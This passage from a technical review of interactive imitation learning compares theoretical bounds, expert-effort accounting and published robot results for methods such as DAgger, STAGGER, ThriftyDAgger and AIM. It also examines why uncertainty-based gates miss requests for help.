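This result depends on the learner having to do better than the noisy demonstrations. Matching the expert's performance, mistakes included, is much easier. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound of order 1/ε² for matching an expert that acts partly at random.

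#### Several experts

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to several experts with different strengths, such as one who drives well on highways and another off-road. The learner can aim to match the majority of the experts who have a clear preference in each state. But every request goes to all the experts, so this would be a poor fit for a fleet with too few supervisors.

### Recoverability

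Even a perfect expert may not help much if a single mistake ruins the task. DAgger's original bound accounts for this with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A task is μ-recoverable if u is at most μ.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, with S possible states and n expert demonstrations, behaviour cloning has a gap of at most order ST²/n, up to a logarithmic factor. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) prove that no method that uses only demonstrations can improve on the T² in the worst case, even when mistakes are recoverable, because the demonstrations may never show how to recover.

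Interaction can reduce the gap to the order of μST/n. The table compares the bounds for S = 1,000, T = 100 and μ = 5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The middle row is for a learner that has an exact model of how its actions change the state, as it might in a simulator, and can use it to infer more of the expert's likely route.

| What the learner has | Gap after n runs | Runs for a gap of 1 |
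|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | ST²/n | 10,000,000 |
| Demonstrations and exact knowledge of the dynamics | ST^1.5/n | 1,000,000 |
| Interaction with the expert | μST/n | 500,000 |

Interaction therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of T/μ, or 20 in this example. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, μ is close to T and the advantage disappears.

These results treat every state separately, so the expert's answer in one state gives the learner no information about any other. A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so it has to generalise. The same paper gives early evidence that generalising across states changes the comparison. For experts that follow a linear rule, the gap from behaviour cloning grows as T² if the rule can change at every step, but an algorithm that uses demonstrations alone can reduce this to T if the rule stays the same.

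### The dispute over interaction

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra cast more general doubt on the value of interaction. Li and Zhang (2024) restate their result in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*. Let Π be the learner's set of possible policies, and let R be the largest possible total cost of a run. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state and Π includes the expert's policy, behaviour cloning has a gap of at most the order of

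R log|Π| / n

after n demonstrations. T does not appear, although R may grow with it.

The result uses the log loss, which sums −log π(a|s) over the expert's actions. This sum measures how likely the policy is to reproduce a whole demonstration, and it is infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to any of the expert's actions.

If policies always take the same action in the same state, training keeps only those that reproduce every demonstration exactly. A policy that would depart from the expert's route in a share p of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Training is therefore unlikely to keep any policy with p well above log|Π|/n. The remaining policies seldom leave the expert's route, and each departure lowers the total reward by at most R.

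This rules out the worst case behind the older T² bound, a policy that is wrong only at step 1, because one demonstration is enough to reject that policy.

The result is also consistent with the table for separate states. If a policy can choose any of A actions in each of S states at each of T steps, there are A^(ST) possible policies, so log|Π| is ST log A. With R = T, the bound becomes ST² log A / n. The second factor of T comes from learning a separate rule for every step, which a robot that uses one network throughout does not need to do.

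Foster, Block and Misra also showed that no interactive method can do better in general with the same number of labelled runs. Interaction can still help on some types of problem, such as the recoverable ones that Rajaraman and colleagues studied.

#### Counting labels by state

Li and Zhang object to counting runs, because an expert who labels a run afterwards has to give T separate answers. They count labelled states instead. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert about it and updates the policy before the next run. After m labels, its gap is at most of the order of

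μT log|Π| / m.

For the same number of labels, behaviour cloning gets m/T demonstrations, so its bound is RT log|Π|/m. STAGGER's bound is smaller by a factor of R/μ.

Suppose T = R = 100, μ = 5 and log|Π| = 50. For a gap of 1, behaviour cloning needs about 5,000 demonstrations, or 500,000 labelled states, while STAGGER needs about 25,000 labels. An interactive label could therefore cost almost 20 times as much as a labelled state in a demonstration before STAGGER lost its advantage. But STAGGER needs 25,000 runs, five times as many as behaviour cloning. Li and Zhang treat running the robot as free, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

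The two sides measure the expert's effort differently, and each is right under its own measure. If effort depends on the number of runs, interaction has no general advantage. If it depends on the number of answers, and mistakes are recoverable, one answer from each of many runs is more useful than many answers from one run, because the policy can improve after each answer.

Recent experiments support the idea that it matters which states the expert labels. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), collecting labels in states the learner had reached raised the success rate from 66.7% to 87.8%, with the total number of labels fixed at 26,373.

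#### Starting from demonstrations

Gated systems usually start with demonstrations and add expert help later. Li and Zhang analyse a similar combination, WARM-STAGGER, which keeps only the policies that agree with the demonstrations and then uses expert labels for individual states.

In one example, the expert normally walks along a cliff edge and occasionally steps onto a safe slope. A mistake on the edge is fatal, while a mistake on the slope leads to a rest area, where the learner stays stuck unless it knows the way out. The expert never visits the rest area, so its demonstrations don't include the way out. STAGGER could query the expert there, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER learns to walk the edge from demonstrations and to leave the rest area from a few queries.

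In an example with S states that Li and Zhang designed to favour WARM-STAGGER, it matches the expert using demonstrations totalling about S steps and a fixed number of questions. Behaviour cloning and STAGGER can still perform badly after about TS labels. The example illustrates why a robot might need both demonstrations and answers to questions. Their general guarantee is only that WARM-STAGGER should not do much worse than behaviour cloning or STAGGER alone.

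### Learners that cannot copy the expert

The bounds for behaviour cloning and STAGGER assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy, but a small network on board a robot may not be able to. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help* that interaction has another advantage when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy.

An expert's choices can be harder to represent than the consequences of those choices. Suppose a robot can pass each of many obstacles equally well on either side, and the expert's choice of side follows a complicated pattern. A policy that copies the expert has to learn this pattern, while a value function only has to assign both sides the same value.

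Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time:

1. The learner runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches.
2. From a set of candidate value functions, the program picks the one that makes the expert's answers look best compared with the learner's current choices.
3. The program makes the learner more likely to take actions with high values under that function.
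4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, averages the resulting policies and moves to the next step of the task.

The expert's true value function must be among the candidates. If the learner and the expert barely differ under the least favourable candidate, they cannot differ greatly under the true one. The learner can therefore perform as well as the expert while often acting differently.

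Demonstrations alone are not enough for this. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions, where any method without interaction still needs a number of demonstrations proportional to S/ε. OVI can solve these tasks by asking about one state that the expert never visits. Even with interaction, knowing only which states are rewarded is not enough, because it does not show which actions lead to them.

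OVI's guarantee allows for a large number of queries, at most of the order of T⁵R⁴ log A log|Q| / ε⁴, where Q is the set of candidate value functions and R is now the largest total reward. A variant reduces this to T³R² log|Q| / ε², but still needs a very large number of runs. With T = 100, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the variant's query bound is of the order of 100 million times log|Q|.

In practice, a simplified version needed far fewer labels. Viano and colleagues tested it on four standard control tasks with ten rounds of labelling. The expert was a network with 64 units in each of its two hidden layers. Behaviour cloning and DAgger also did well when the learner was the same size, but they got worse as it shrank. OVI still performed well with two units per layer. DAgger also queries the expert, so interaction alone did not explain the difference; the learner also had to stop trying to copy every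 action.

### Human experts and deep networks

Human experts violate several of these assumptions. They do not always act the same way in the same state, and they may respond to something the robot's sensors cannot detect. In that case, no policy based on the robot's observations can match them exactly, however many labels it is trained on.

The labelling study by Laskey and colleagues showed that people are also poor at giving the isolated answers that STAGGER needs. Handing over control for a single action is no better, because it brings back rapid switching, a problem that *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) also describes.

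The bounds also ignore the time spent switching control between the learner and the expert. Under LazyDAgger's formula, if each switch takes as long as five actions, 1,000 labels take about nine times as much of the expert's time when they come from one-action interventions as from 50-action interventions. Labels from long interventions may be less informative, however, because neighbouring states are similar. Li and Zhang acknowledge that a short stretch of correction may take less effort than separate answers about the same states, but leave this to future work. The theory therefore does not yet show how long an intervention should be.

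RAVIOLI's rule is impractical for large deep networks because it requires a search through every model that still fits the expert's answers. An ensemble can approximate this search, but it compares only a handful of models and can miss the one that would have triggered a request.

Training can also find a policy that fits the demonstrations for the wrong reason. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a behaviour-cloning policy for agile flight chose the same manoeuvre as the expert in 98.0% of held-out frames but failed all 60 of its missions. It had mostly learned to continue what the aircraft was already doing, and replacing the camera image or the goal hardly changed its commands. The failure is consistent with the log-loss bound, which depends on agreement over whole runs. If errors were independent, a policy with 98% agreement per frame would match the expert for 100 frames in a row only 13% of the time.

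More labels do not help if the network cannot learn the task. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) describes two animal-tracking tasks in which accuracy stayed at 0% after a round of DAgger. The paper attributes this to the tasks' complexity rather than to distribution shift, although DAgger added only 50 recordings per task.

Most of these methods also let the learner make mistakes. RAVIOLI acts before it decides whether to ask the expert, so the answer can improve later runs but cannot prevent a crash in the current one. The bounds treat a crash only as a loss of at most R, and the analysis of STAGGER does not count crashes during training. A gate can prevent many crashes by handing control to the expert, but the learner then visits different states from those assumed in the proofs.

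## Measured savings in expert effort and results on real robots

A method that reduces one kind of expert effort can increase another. For example, when a robot folded cloth under LazyDAgger, its operator switched control less than half as often as under SafeDAgger but performed more actions. The survey *Physical AI* describes expert queries, robot requests and human takeovers as different trade-offs among expert effort, safety and the range of situations the data covers.

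Studies report some or all of these quantities:

- Interventions, the number of times the expert takes control.
- Expert actions, the number of steps the expert controls. Each one is also a label for training.
- Monitoring time, during which the expert watches but does not act.
- Unaided success, the share of runs that the trained learner completes alone.
- Assisted success, the share that the learner and expert complete together if the gate stays on after training.

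Assisted success matters most for robots that will always have a person on call. *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025) studies such robots, which ask an operator for help so that nobody has to monitor them constantly. But assisted success can be high simply because the expert does all the difficult parts, so it means little without a measure of how much the expert helped.

### Threading a ring over a peg

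Hoque and colleagues measured all of these except monitoring time when they tested ThriftyDAgger on the simulated ring-and-peg task. With each interactive method, the learner started from the same 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps, including steps the human controlled. The human made corrections with a keyboard, and the simulator paused until each key press. The trained learners then made 100 runs alone and 20 with help available.

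| Method | Interventions per successful training run | Expert actions per successful training run | Interventions in all training | Expert actions in all training | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 84 | 4,153 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 124 | 1,705 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 82 | 996 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
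| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 334 | 1,540 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best learner, ahead even of the human-gated HG-DAgger. Some of that lead may come from having more data, since ThriftyDAgger collected 2.4 times as many expert actions as HG-DAgger. But more data cannot explain all of it, because a version of ThriftyDAgger without the novelty trigger collected 2,555 expert actions, 1.5 times as many as HG-DAgger, and its learner succeeded in only 49 of 100 runs.

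The training totals for each method add up to exactly 10,000 steps, so they describe a single training run and do not show how much results would vary between training runs. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger also disappeared on a second simulated task, stacking one cube on another. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 52 of 100 runs and HG-DAgger in 56, although ThriftyDAgger again used more expert actions (4,196 against 2,858).

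SafeDAgger's results show how much assisted success can depend on the expert. Its learner did no better alone than one trained by behaviour cloning, but it succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with help because the human took over about four times in each successful run. LazyDAgger's learner did better alone than SafeDAgger's but succeeded less often with help.

After training, ThriftyDAgger needed more help than HG-DAgger. Over the 20 assisted runs, it used 27 interventions and 426 expert actions, while HG-DAgger used 23 and 342. At that stage, ThriftyDAgger could save the expert's time only because the expert didn't have to watch the robot.

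### When ThriftyDAgger costs the expert less

During training, ThriftyDAgger interrupted the human less often than HG-DAgger but kept them in control for longer. Which method costs less therefore depends on L, the time for a complete handover in both directions, measured in actions. By ThriftyDAgger's burden formula, the expert's time per successful training run is

ThriftyDAgger: 0.88 L + 43.6

HG-DAgger: 1.49 L + 20.3.

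The two are equal when 0.61 L = 23.3, so L ≈ 38. ThriftyDAgger therefore saves the expert effort only if a complete handover takes longer than about 38 actions. In the study where people supervised three robots on the same task, participants needed about two seconds per action. At that pace, 38 actions would take more than a minute, far longer than a handover to someone already at the keyboard.

Failed runs also cost the expert time. Over the whole of training, the two methods are equal when

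84 L + 4,153 = 124 L + 1,705,

which gives L ≈ 61. There is no such break-even point with LazyDAgger, which used slightly fewer interventions than ThriftyDAgger and less than a quarter of the expert actions. Compared with LazyDAgger, ThriftyDAgger spent more of the expert's time and got a better learner for it.

#### With monitoring included

These sums treat watching the robot as free. Under HG-DAgger, the human also had to watch the 97.1 steps that the robot controlled in an average successful run. Let w be the cost of watching one step, as a fraction of the cost of controlling one. HG-DAgger's cost per successful run becomes

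1.49 L + 20.3 + 97.1 w.

If watching takes as much effort as controlling (w = 1), this is 117.4 steps plus the handovers. ThriftyDAgger takes 43.6 steps plus fewer handovers, so it requires less effort however quick a handover is. Even with instant handovers, it requires less effort if w is more than 23.3 / 97.1, or about 0.24. ThriftyDAgger would therefore save a good deal of time for an expert who could do other work between requests, but probably none for one who has to sit beside the robot anyway.

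Somebody may also need to watch a robot-gated learner, for instance to stop it from damaging itself. In that case, with w = 1, the effort ThriftyDAgger requires rises to 103.6 steps plus handovers, and it loses most of its advantage over HG-DAgger.

The three-robot study measured participants' time directly. They spent an average of 365 seconds controlling robots under ThriftyDAgger. Under HG-DAgger they spent 533 seconds in control and had to pay attention for the full 793-second session, although part of that was extra time the computer took to draw all three robots.

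### Routing a cable with a surgical robot

Hoque and colleagues repeated the comparison with HG-DAgger on a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. Software kept the gripper out of the area around each peg, so the human did not have to prevent collisions with the pegs. With each method, the robot started from 25 demonstrations and practised for 1,500 steps.

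The ThriftyDAgger learner succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs and the HG-DAgger learner in 10 of 15. A difference of two runs could easily be chance. Behaviour cloning failed in all 15, but it had only the original 25 demonstrations, with no extra data to match the corrections. With help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded every time. Each used six interventions, with 23 expert actions for ThriftyDAgger and 41 for HG-DAgger.

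In training, ThriftyDAgger used 27 interventions and 347 expert actions, against 31 and 301 for HG-DAgger. The break-even point is therefore

L = (347 − 301) / (31 − 27) = 11.5 actions.

The system turned the operator's hand movements into one action per second, so a handover would have to take about 12 seconds for ThriftyDAgger to save time. If a step spent monitoring counts as much as a step spent controlling the robot, HG-DAgger required the operator's attention for all 1,500 steps and ThriftyDAgger for 347.

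The 1,500 steps don't include the unaided test runs that ThriftyDAgger used to train its estimate of risk. The robot made five of these runs after every 500 steps, which adds about 15 runs to the 21 in its training total. Somebody had to put the cable back in its starting position before each one. Resetting takes little effort in a simulator, but on a real robot it can take longer than the correction itself.

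### The AIM driving benchmark

Cai and colleagues compared AIM, their gate based on predicted disagreement, with human-gated and robot-gated methods in the MetaDrive simulator, where the car had to reach its destination through heavy traffic without hitting anything. Each method could use up to 2,000 "expert-involved steps". They trained five learners per method and tested each learner without help in 50 runs on roads not used in training. The success rates below are averages for the best version of each learner. PVP is a human-gated method that learns from interventions by training a value function.

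| Method | Who decides on the handover | Expert actions | Total steps of practice | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Robot | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |
| PVP | Human | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| EnsembleDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| Behaviour cloning | No handovers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.33 |

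Every step of practice with a human-gated method counts towards the 2,000, because the expert has to watch, whereas only the steps that the expert controls count for a robot-gated method. In the notation used for ThriftyDAgger, this sets w to 1 for human-gated methods and assumes that the robot's unsupervised practice takes no expert effort.

If only expert actions counted, the human-gated methods would seem to require much less expert effort than AIM. HG-DAgger used fewer than half as many expert actions as AIM, and PVP used about a fifth as many. They also had to stop after 2,000 steps of practice, so the benchmark did not test how well their learners would drive after 1,900 expert actions. The results do show that AIM makes better use of an expert who would otherwise have to watch the whole time.

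The comparison among robot-gated methods is fairer, since the same counting rule applies to all of them. With almost the same number of expert actions, AIM's learner succeeded far more often than EnsembleDAgger's or ThriftyDAgger's. ThriftyDAgger did no better than HG-DAgger, even though the counting rule favoured it and it had more than twice as many expert actions. ThriftyDAgger's lead on the ring task may therefore not extend to driving.

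AIM also reduced the number of expert actions in a simpler test, where an agent had to find its way through four rooms and open the doors between them. AIM reached a success rate of 0.63 with about 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger reached 0.42 with 2,000. HG-DAgger used about 200 expert actions, but its success rate was 0.20.

The expert in both tests was again a neural network, which needs no time to understand the situation, and the benchmark does not penalize handovers. AIM could therefore save less effort for a human driver. Cai and colleagues used a network because tests with people take a long time and give variable results.

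### Physical robots in 2025 and 2026

#### AutoIntervene

Tang and Zhi tested AutoIntervene on seven tasks with two real robot arms, including folding a towel and packing a box with a lid. For each task, they trained a policy on 30 demonstrations and then improved it over two rounds of corrections, with five successful runs per round. In one condition the program switched control automatically, and in the other the operator chose when to switch. They trained a third policy on ten extra full demonstrations instead of corrections. They then ran each policy 25 times per task without help.

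| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Average success alone | Extra operator control per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 0 s |
| Ten full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
| Corrections, with the operator switching control | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Corrections, with AutoIntervene switching control | 80.0% | 123 s |

AutoIntervene used 74% less operator control than the extra demonstrations and 32% less than manual switching. Tang and Zhi attribute the 32% saving partly to when control returns to the robot, because a person switching manually may carry on into parts of the task that the robot can already do. Manual switching had a higher success rate on two of the seven tasks, but by only one run in 25 on each.

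The times include only the periods when the operator was controlling the robot, not time spent watching or waiting. The operator's control arms moved along with the robot's arms, so the operator could take over without first lining them up. This makes a handover quick only if the operator is already beside the controls.

Tang and Zhi also adapted the gates of LazyDAgger and RND-DAgger to their robot and tested them on opening the box. In ten runs that needed no help, LazyDAgger's gate called the operator unnecessarily in eight and RND-DAgger's in nine, while AutoIntervene's never did. In runs where the box had moved, LazyDAgger's gate never gave control back correctly after a valid takeover, because the policy's actions stayed too different from the operator's. Tang and Zhi tested their own versions of the rival gates on one task, but the results suggest that savings measured in simulation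 may not hold on a new robot.

#### TimelyDAgger

A gate can also save effort by making each expert action more useful. For TimelyDAgger, Zhao and colleagues kept the number of expert actions fixed and varied the moment of takeover. In a simulated drawer task, the learner had trouble with one grasp. Its success rate after retraining was 42% if the expert took over at the start and 78% if the takeover came at step 80. The early takeover used expert actions on movements the robot could already make.

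They then compared methods in 15 simulated settings, again with the same number of expert actions for each method within a setting. The published results give these average success rates:

- TimelyDAgger: 70%
- Diff-DAgger: 52%
- full demonstrations: 49%
- HG-DAgger: 47%

The low figure for HG-DAgger is weak evidence about human judgement, because the expert was a program and a fixed rule determined when it took over. The rule reacted to failure, and a person might have stepped in sooner.

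In a further test, a real robot had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board that had been moved from its training position. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate for the same number of expert actions, followed by HG-DAgger and then full demonstrations. The results come from "selected sequences of 30 consecutive trials per method", so the choice of sequence may have affected the comparison.

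#### ASkDAgger and the price of an answer

Luijkx and colleagues describe ASkDAgger, in which the expert can approve a robot's plan, correct it, or relabel it if it is wrong. For example, if the robot is told to insert a yellow bolt but plans to insert a red one, the expert can save the plan as the right answer to a command to insert a red bolt. In the engine-assembly test, relabelling took 7.5 seconds on average. It adds little time beyond that because the robot does not carry out a relabelled plan.

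Whether ASkDAgger saves effort depends on what each kind of answer costs. Luijkx and colleagues compared it with other robot-gated methods on simulated tasks, with a program as the expert, under three assumptions:

| Assumption about cost | Result for ASkDAgger |
|---|---|
| Only providing a correct plan takes real effort | Clearly higher success for the same effort |
| Approving a plan takes as much effort as providing one | Similar success in training, but better results with unfamiliar objects |
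| Relabelling takes as much effort too | Highest total effort in training, but still better results with unfamiliar objects |

The times come from a video of one 45-minute session and do not measure mental effort. The engine test did not compare the approach with another method, so it shows that the approach works on a real arm but not how much effort it saves there.

#### Fewer takeovers as the robot improves

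Robots can also need less help simply because they get better at the task. *Recova* (2026) combines DAgger training with skills that let a robot recover from some failures by itself. While a robot was learning to draw a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations, people controlled the robots for 11% of the combined station time. Across all the tasks, DAgger training raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Those skills can spare a person from rescuing the robot during ordinary use, but these results are not evidence that the robot chose better moments to ask.

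A good gate should sometimes use more of the expert's time. In the whiteboard test in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, the robot asked for more help after the person changed strokes, and human control rose to a total of about 35 steps over 25 runs. A gate that asked for less help would have saved effort but left the robot with too little data on the new movement.

### The studies compared

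The studies use different experts, tasks and measures, so their percentages cannot be ranked. The table lists the savings measured in each test and what its figures leave out.

| Test | Expert | Hardware | Trials | What it saved | What it did not count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger, racing | Program | Simulator | Three test tracks | Expert's share of driving, compared with DAgger | Number of handovers |
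| LazyDAgger, folding cloth | Human | Two-armed robot | 10 per method | 60% of switches, compared with SafeDAgger | Monitoring |
| Hoque and colleagues, ring and peg | Human | Simulated arm | 100 alone and 20 with help per method | 32% of interventions, compared with HG-DAgger, but with 2.4 times the expert actions | Monitoring and extra test runs |
| Hoque and colleagues, cable routing | Human | da Vinci surgical robot | 15 alone and 15 with help per method | 13% of interventions, compared with HG-DAgger, but with 15% more expert actions | Monitoring, resets and extra test runs |
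| Cai and colleagues, driving | Neural network | Simulator | 50 for each of five learners per method | Monitoring, compared with HG-DAgger, but with about twice the expert actions | Handover time and the robot's own practice |
| Tang and Zhi, seven tasks | Human | Two real arms | 25 per task and method | 32% of control time, compared with manual switching | Monitoring and waiting |
| Zhao and colleagues, plugging in a cable | Human | Real robot with two grippers | 30 selected trials per method | No expert actions, but higher success for the same number | Monitoring and handover time |
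| Luijkx and colleagues, engine assembly | Human | Real arm | 150 demonstrations, no rival method | About 3 seconds for each plan approved instead of corrected | Mental effort |
| *Recova*, drawing a tile | Human | Real robot | 7 or 8 runs per round | All takeovers by the fourth round, compared with the first | Monitoring |
| *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, wiping a whiteboard | Human | Real arm | 25 runs before retraining | Nothing; requests rose when the person's method changed | Success rate of the retrained policy |

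## Errors the learner makes without asking for help

In a robot-gated system, a missed request is a case where the learner needs the expert but does not ask. The robot may then fail, and because nobody takes over, the training data gains no example of the correct action. The next policy is likely to make the same mistake. Missed requests also take none of the expert's time, so a gate that misses many can look efficient.

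Few studies count missed requests, but Hoque and colleagues counted them when testing LazyDAgger on folding cloth. LazyDAgger failed in 2 of 10 trials, both times because the gate did not call the human even though the robot's action was far from the human's. SafeDAgger failed this way in 3 of 10 trials. The two methods return control differently but use the same rule to request help, a classifier that predicts this discrepancy, so it makes sense that they missed requests at a similar rate. Neither method learned during the test, so the counts do not show whether further training would have helped.

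### Ensemble members that make the same mistake

Suppose three networks steer at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 where the expert would steer at 0. Their variance is about 0.00007, the same as if they had steered at 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 and the expert had agreed with them. Variance measures how far the networks' actions are from their own average, not from the expert's action.

Ensemble members tend to share mistakes because they learn from the same demonstrations. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the effect for groups of AI models that grade answers. If J models make errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their expected disagreement is

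σ² (1 − ρ) (J − 1) / J.

With five models, the disagreement is 0.8σ² if their errors are unrelated, but only 0.08σ² if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, even though each model's errors are just as large. Adding more models barely helps, since it can raise the second figure to at most 0.1σ². The paper concludes that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error without an outside check or further assumptions. For a robot, the outside check could be the expert's action or the outcome of the task.

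*Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured shared errors in two AI models that triaged 82,332 cases. Each model was wrong in 19% to 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%, 3.5 times as many. The two models agreed in 57% of the cases that the system got wrong. The proportions may be different for robots, but any gate that asks for help only when models disagree would miss the errors on which they agree.

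### Familiar states where the policy is still wrong

Menda and colleagues expect a learner with low doubt to act much like the expert, because its doubt is low only near the training data. This fails if the learner cannot learn the right action from that data, for example because its networks are too small. More labels shrink the random differences between the networks but not the error they share, so the learner's doubt may drop below the threshold while the policy is as wrong as before.

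Cai and colleagues make the same objection to gates based on variance, and illustrate it with a simulated drive. The car ahead suddenly turns right and the expert considers an intervention necessary, but the ensemble's variance does not signal the danger, perhaps because following another car is routine and the networks agree on carrying on. In a second drive, with a more proficient learner, the variance triggers a request in a bend that the learner could handle. These are only two drives, chosen as illustrations, and the published curves are averaged over 20 steps, which could hide a brief rise in variance.

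In a broader test from the same study, Cai and colleagues took states in which the expert turned sharply or braked hard and measured how often the learner's action differed from the expert's by more than a set tolerance. This rate fell faster with AIM than with EnsembleDAgger or ThriftyDAgger, even though AIM requested fewer interventions during the first 4,000 steps. They conclude that fixed uncertainty thresholds lead to too few requests in dangerous states. The evidence for this is indirect, because the test counted the learner's errors rather than its missed requests.

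Xue, An and Yan claim in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a learner can become certain in dangerous areas after a few visits. Their evidence is a single simulated drive. At two moments the car is heading in a dangerous direction, and at one of them an ensemble gate has a low probability of requesting help. This shows a missed request, but not that repeated visits caused it, because they don't compare the same place before and after those visits. They explain the miss differently, saying that uncertainty depends on how complex the scene is and is a poor guide to where the danger lies.

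The paper's own method, AGSA, trains its gate on human feedback. After a request, the person marks whether it was justified and whether the latest intervention went better than the previous one. On the same drive, the AGSA gate had a high probability of requesting help at both dangerous moments. But people give this feedback only when the gate makes a request, so it directly corrects needless requests but not missed ones.

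In a test with human participants, the AGSA learner succeeded in 40% of drives on new roads and the EnsembleDAgger learner in none. EnsembleDAgger had involved the human in 86.5% of training steps, compared with 39.5% for AGSA, so too few requests overall cannot explain its result.

### Estimates that are wrong outside their training data

A classifier that predicts disagreement, or a network that estimates risk, can be wrong in states unlike its training data. In the cloth trial, the robot started with only 20 demonstrations, and cloth can crumple in many ways they do not include. ThriftyDAgger adds a novelty trigger for this reason, but that trigger can fail if the ensemble's members agree on the wrong action.

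Many vision-language-action models produce movements as tokens and give each token a probability, which could serve as a ready-made measure of confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared this confidence with success for four models in simulation. With one of them, OpenVLA, confidence became a better guide to success until about halfway through a task, then stopped improving or got worse. The probability applies only to the next movement, so the model could still give that movement a high probability after a failure it could not undo.

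Averaging confidence over all the steps so far separated successes from failures better, but the averages were still far higher than the actual success rates. Near the end of one set of tasks, almost none of the runs in the lowest-confidence group succeeded, even though their average confidence was high.

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested whether OpenVLA's confidence was lower in runs that failed. The model attempted 100 simulated tasks and failed 42. Its confidence was slightly worse than chance at identifying the failures, scoring 0.45 on a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

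### Dangers the sensors do not show

A gate that uses only the current observation cannot distinguish between situations that produce the same observation. Suppose a floor looks the same wet or dry, is wet 5% of the time, and always makes the robot slip when wet. The best possible risk estimate is then 5% on every approach. If the robot asks for help only when the estimated risk is above 10%, it never asks and slips whenever the floor is wet. Lowering the threshold to 4% makes it ask every time, even when the floor is dry.

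SafeDAgger's gate has even less information, because it receives only the features that the learner's network extracts from the camera image. If the network discards a detail, the gate cannot use it. The same is true of any detector that relies solely on a robot model's internal features. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds readings of the robot's position and gripper. A normal grasp and a failed one can look similar in the camera image, but how far the gripper is open distinguishes them.

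### What small trials can establish

With help available, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in all 20 runs of the ring task and all 15 runs of the cable task. These results are compatible with a substantial failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

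| Successes | Highest failure rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 26% |
| 15 of 15 | 18% |
| 20 of 20 | 14% |
| 100 of 100 | 3% |
| 299 of 299 | 1% |

For larger trials, 3/n is a good approximation of the limit. The limit applies only to the conditions tested, so 20 successes in a laboratory are weak evidence of success in a crowded kitchen.

Trials with some failures give equally imprecise estimates. The 2 missed requests in 10 cloth-folding trials are compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 56%, so they do not show that LazyDAgger missed fewer than SafeDAgger.

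Measuring how often a gate fails to request help when the learner needs it takes even more runs, because only runs in which the learner needs help count. Sentinel, the two-part failure detector, raised an alarm in all ten failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, but its miss rate on that task could still be as high as 26%. To show that the rate is below 5%, Sentinel would have to catch 59 failures in a row. If the robot failed in 5% of runs, collecting those failures would take about 1,180 runs.

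### Ways to reduce missed requests

#### Using several signals

Adding a second signal reduces missed requests if either signal can trigger a request to the expert, but it also produces more false alarms. Agia and colleagues report that Sentinel, which works this way, caught more than 97% of failures across their simulated and real tests, 18% more than either of its detectors alone.

Römer and colleagues' FIPER flags a failure only when both of its signals are high, because either can be high in a successful run. It therefore misses failures in familiar scenes and failures in which the policy's plans show little uncertainty.

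A second signal helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Two signals that each miss 20% of failures would together miss 4% if their misses were independent. If their misses coincided 3.5 times as often as that, as the triage models' errors did, they would together miss 14%. A second ensemble trained on the same demonstrations would probably miss many of the same failures and so add little.

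#### Training confidence on successes and failures

Godwin adjusted OpenVLA by training it on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. The training raised the model's confidence in the successful run relative to the failed one at about the same point in time. The ranking score rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A linear classifier that used the unmodified model's features scored 0.64 and left task success unchanged. The test was too small to show that adjusting the model was better than adding the classifier.

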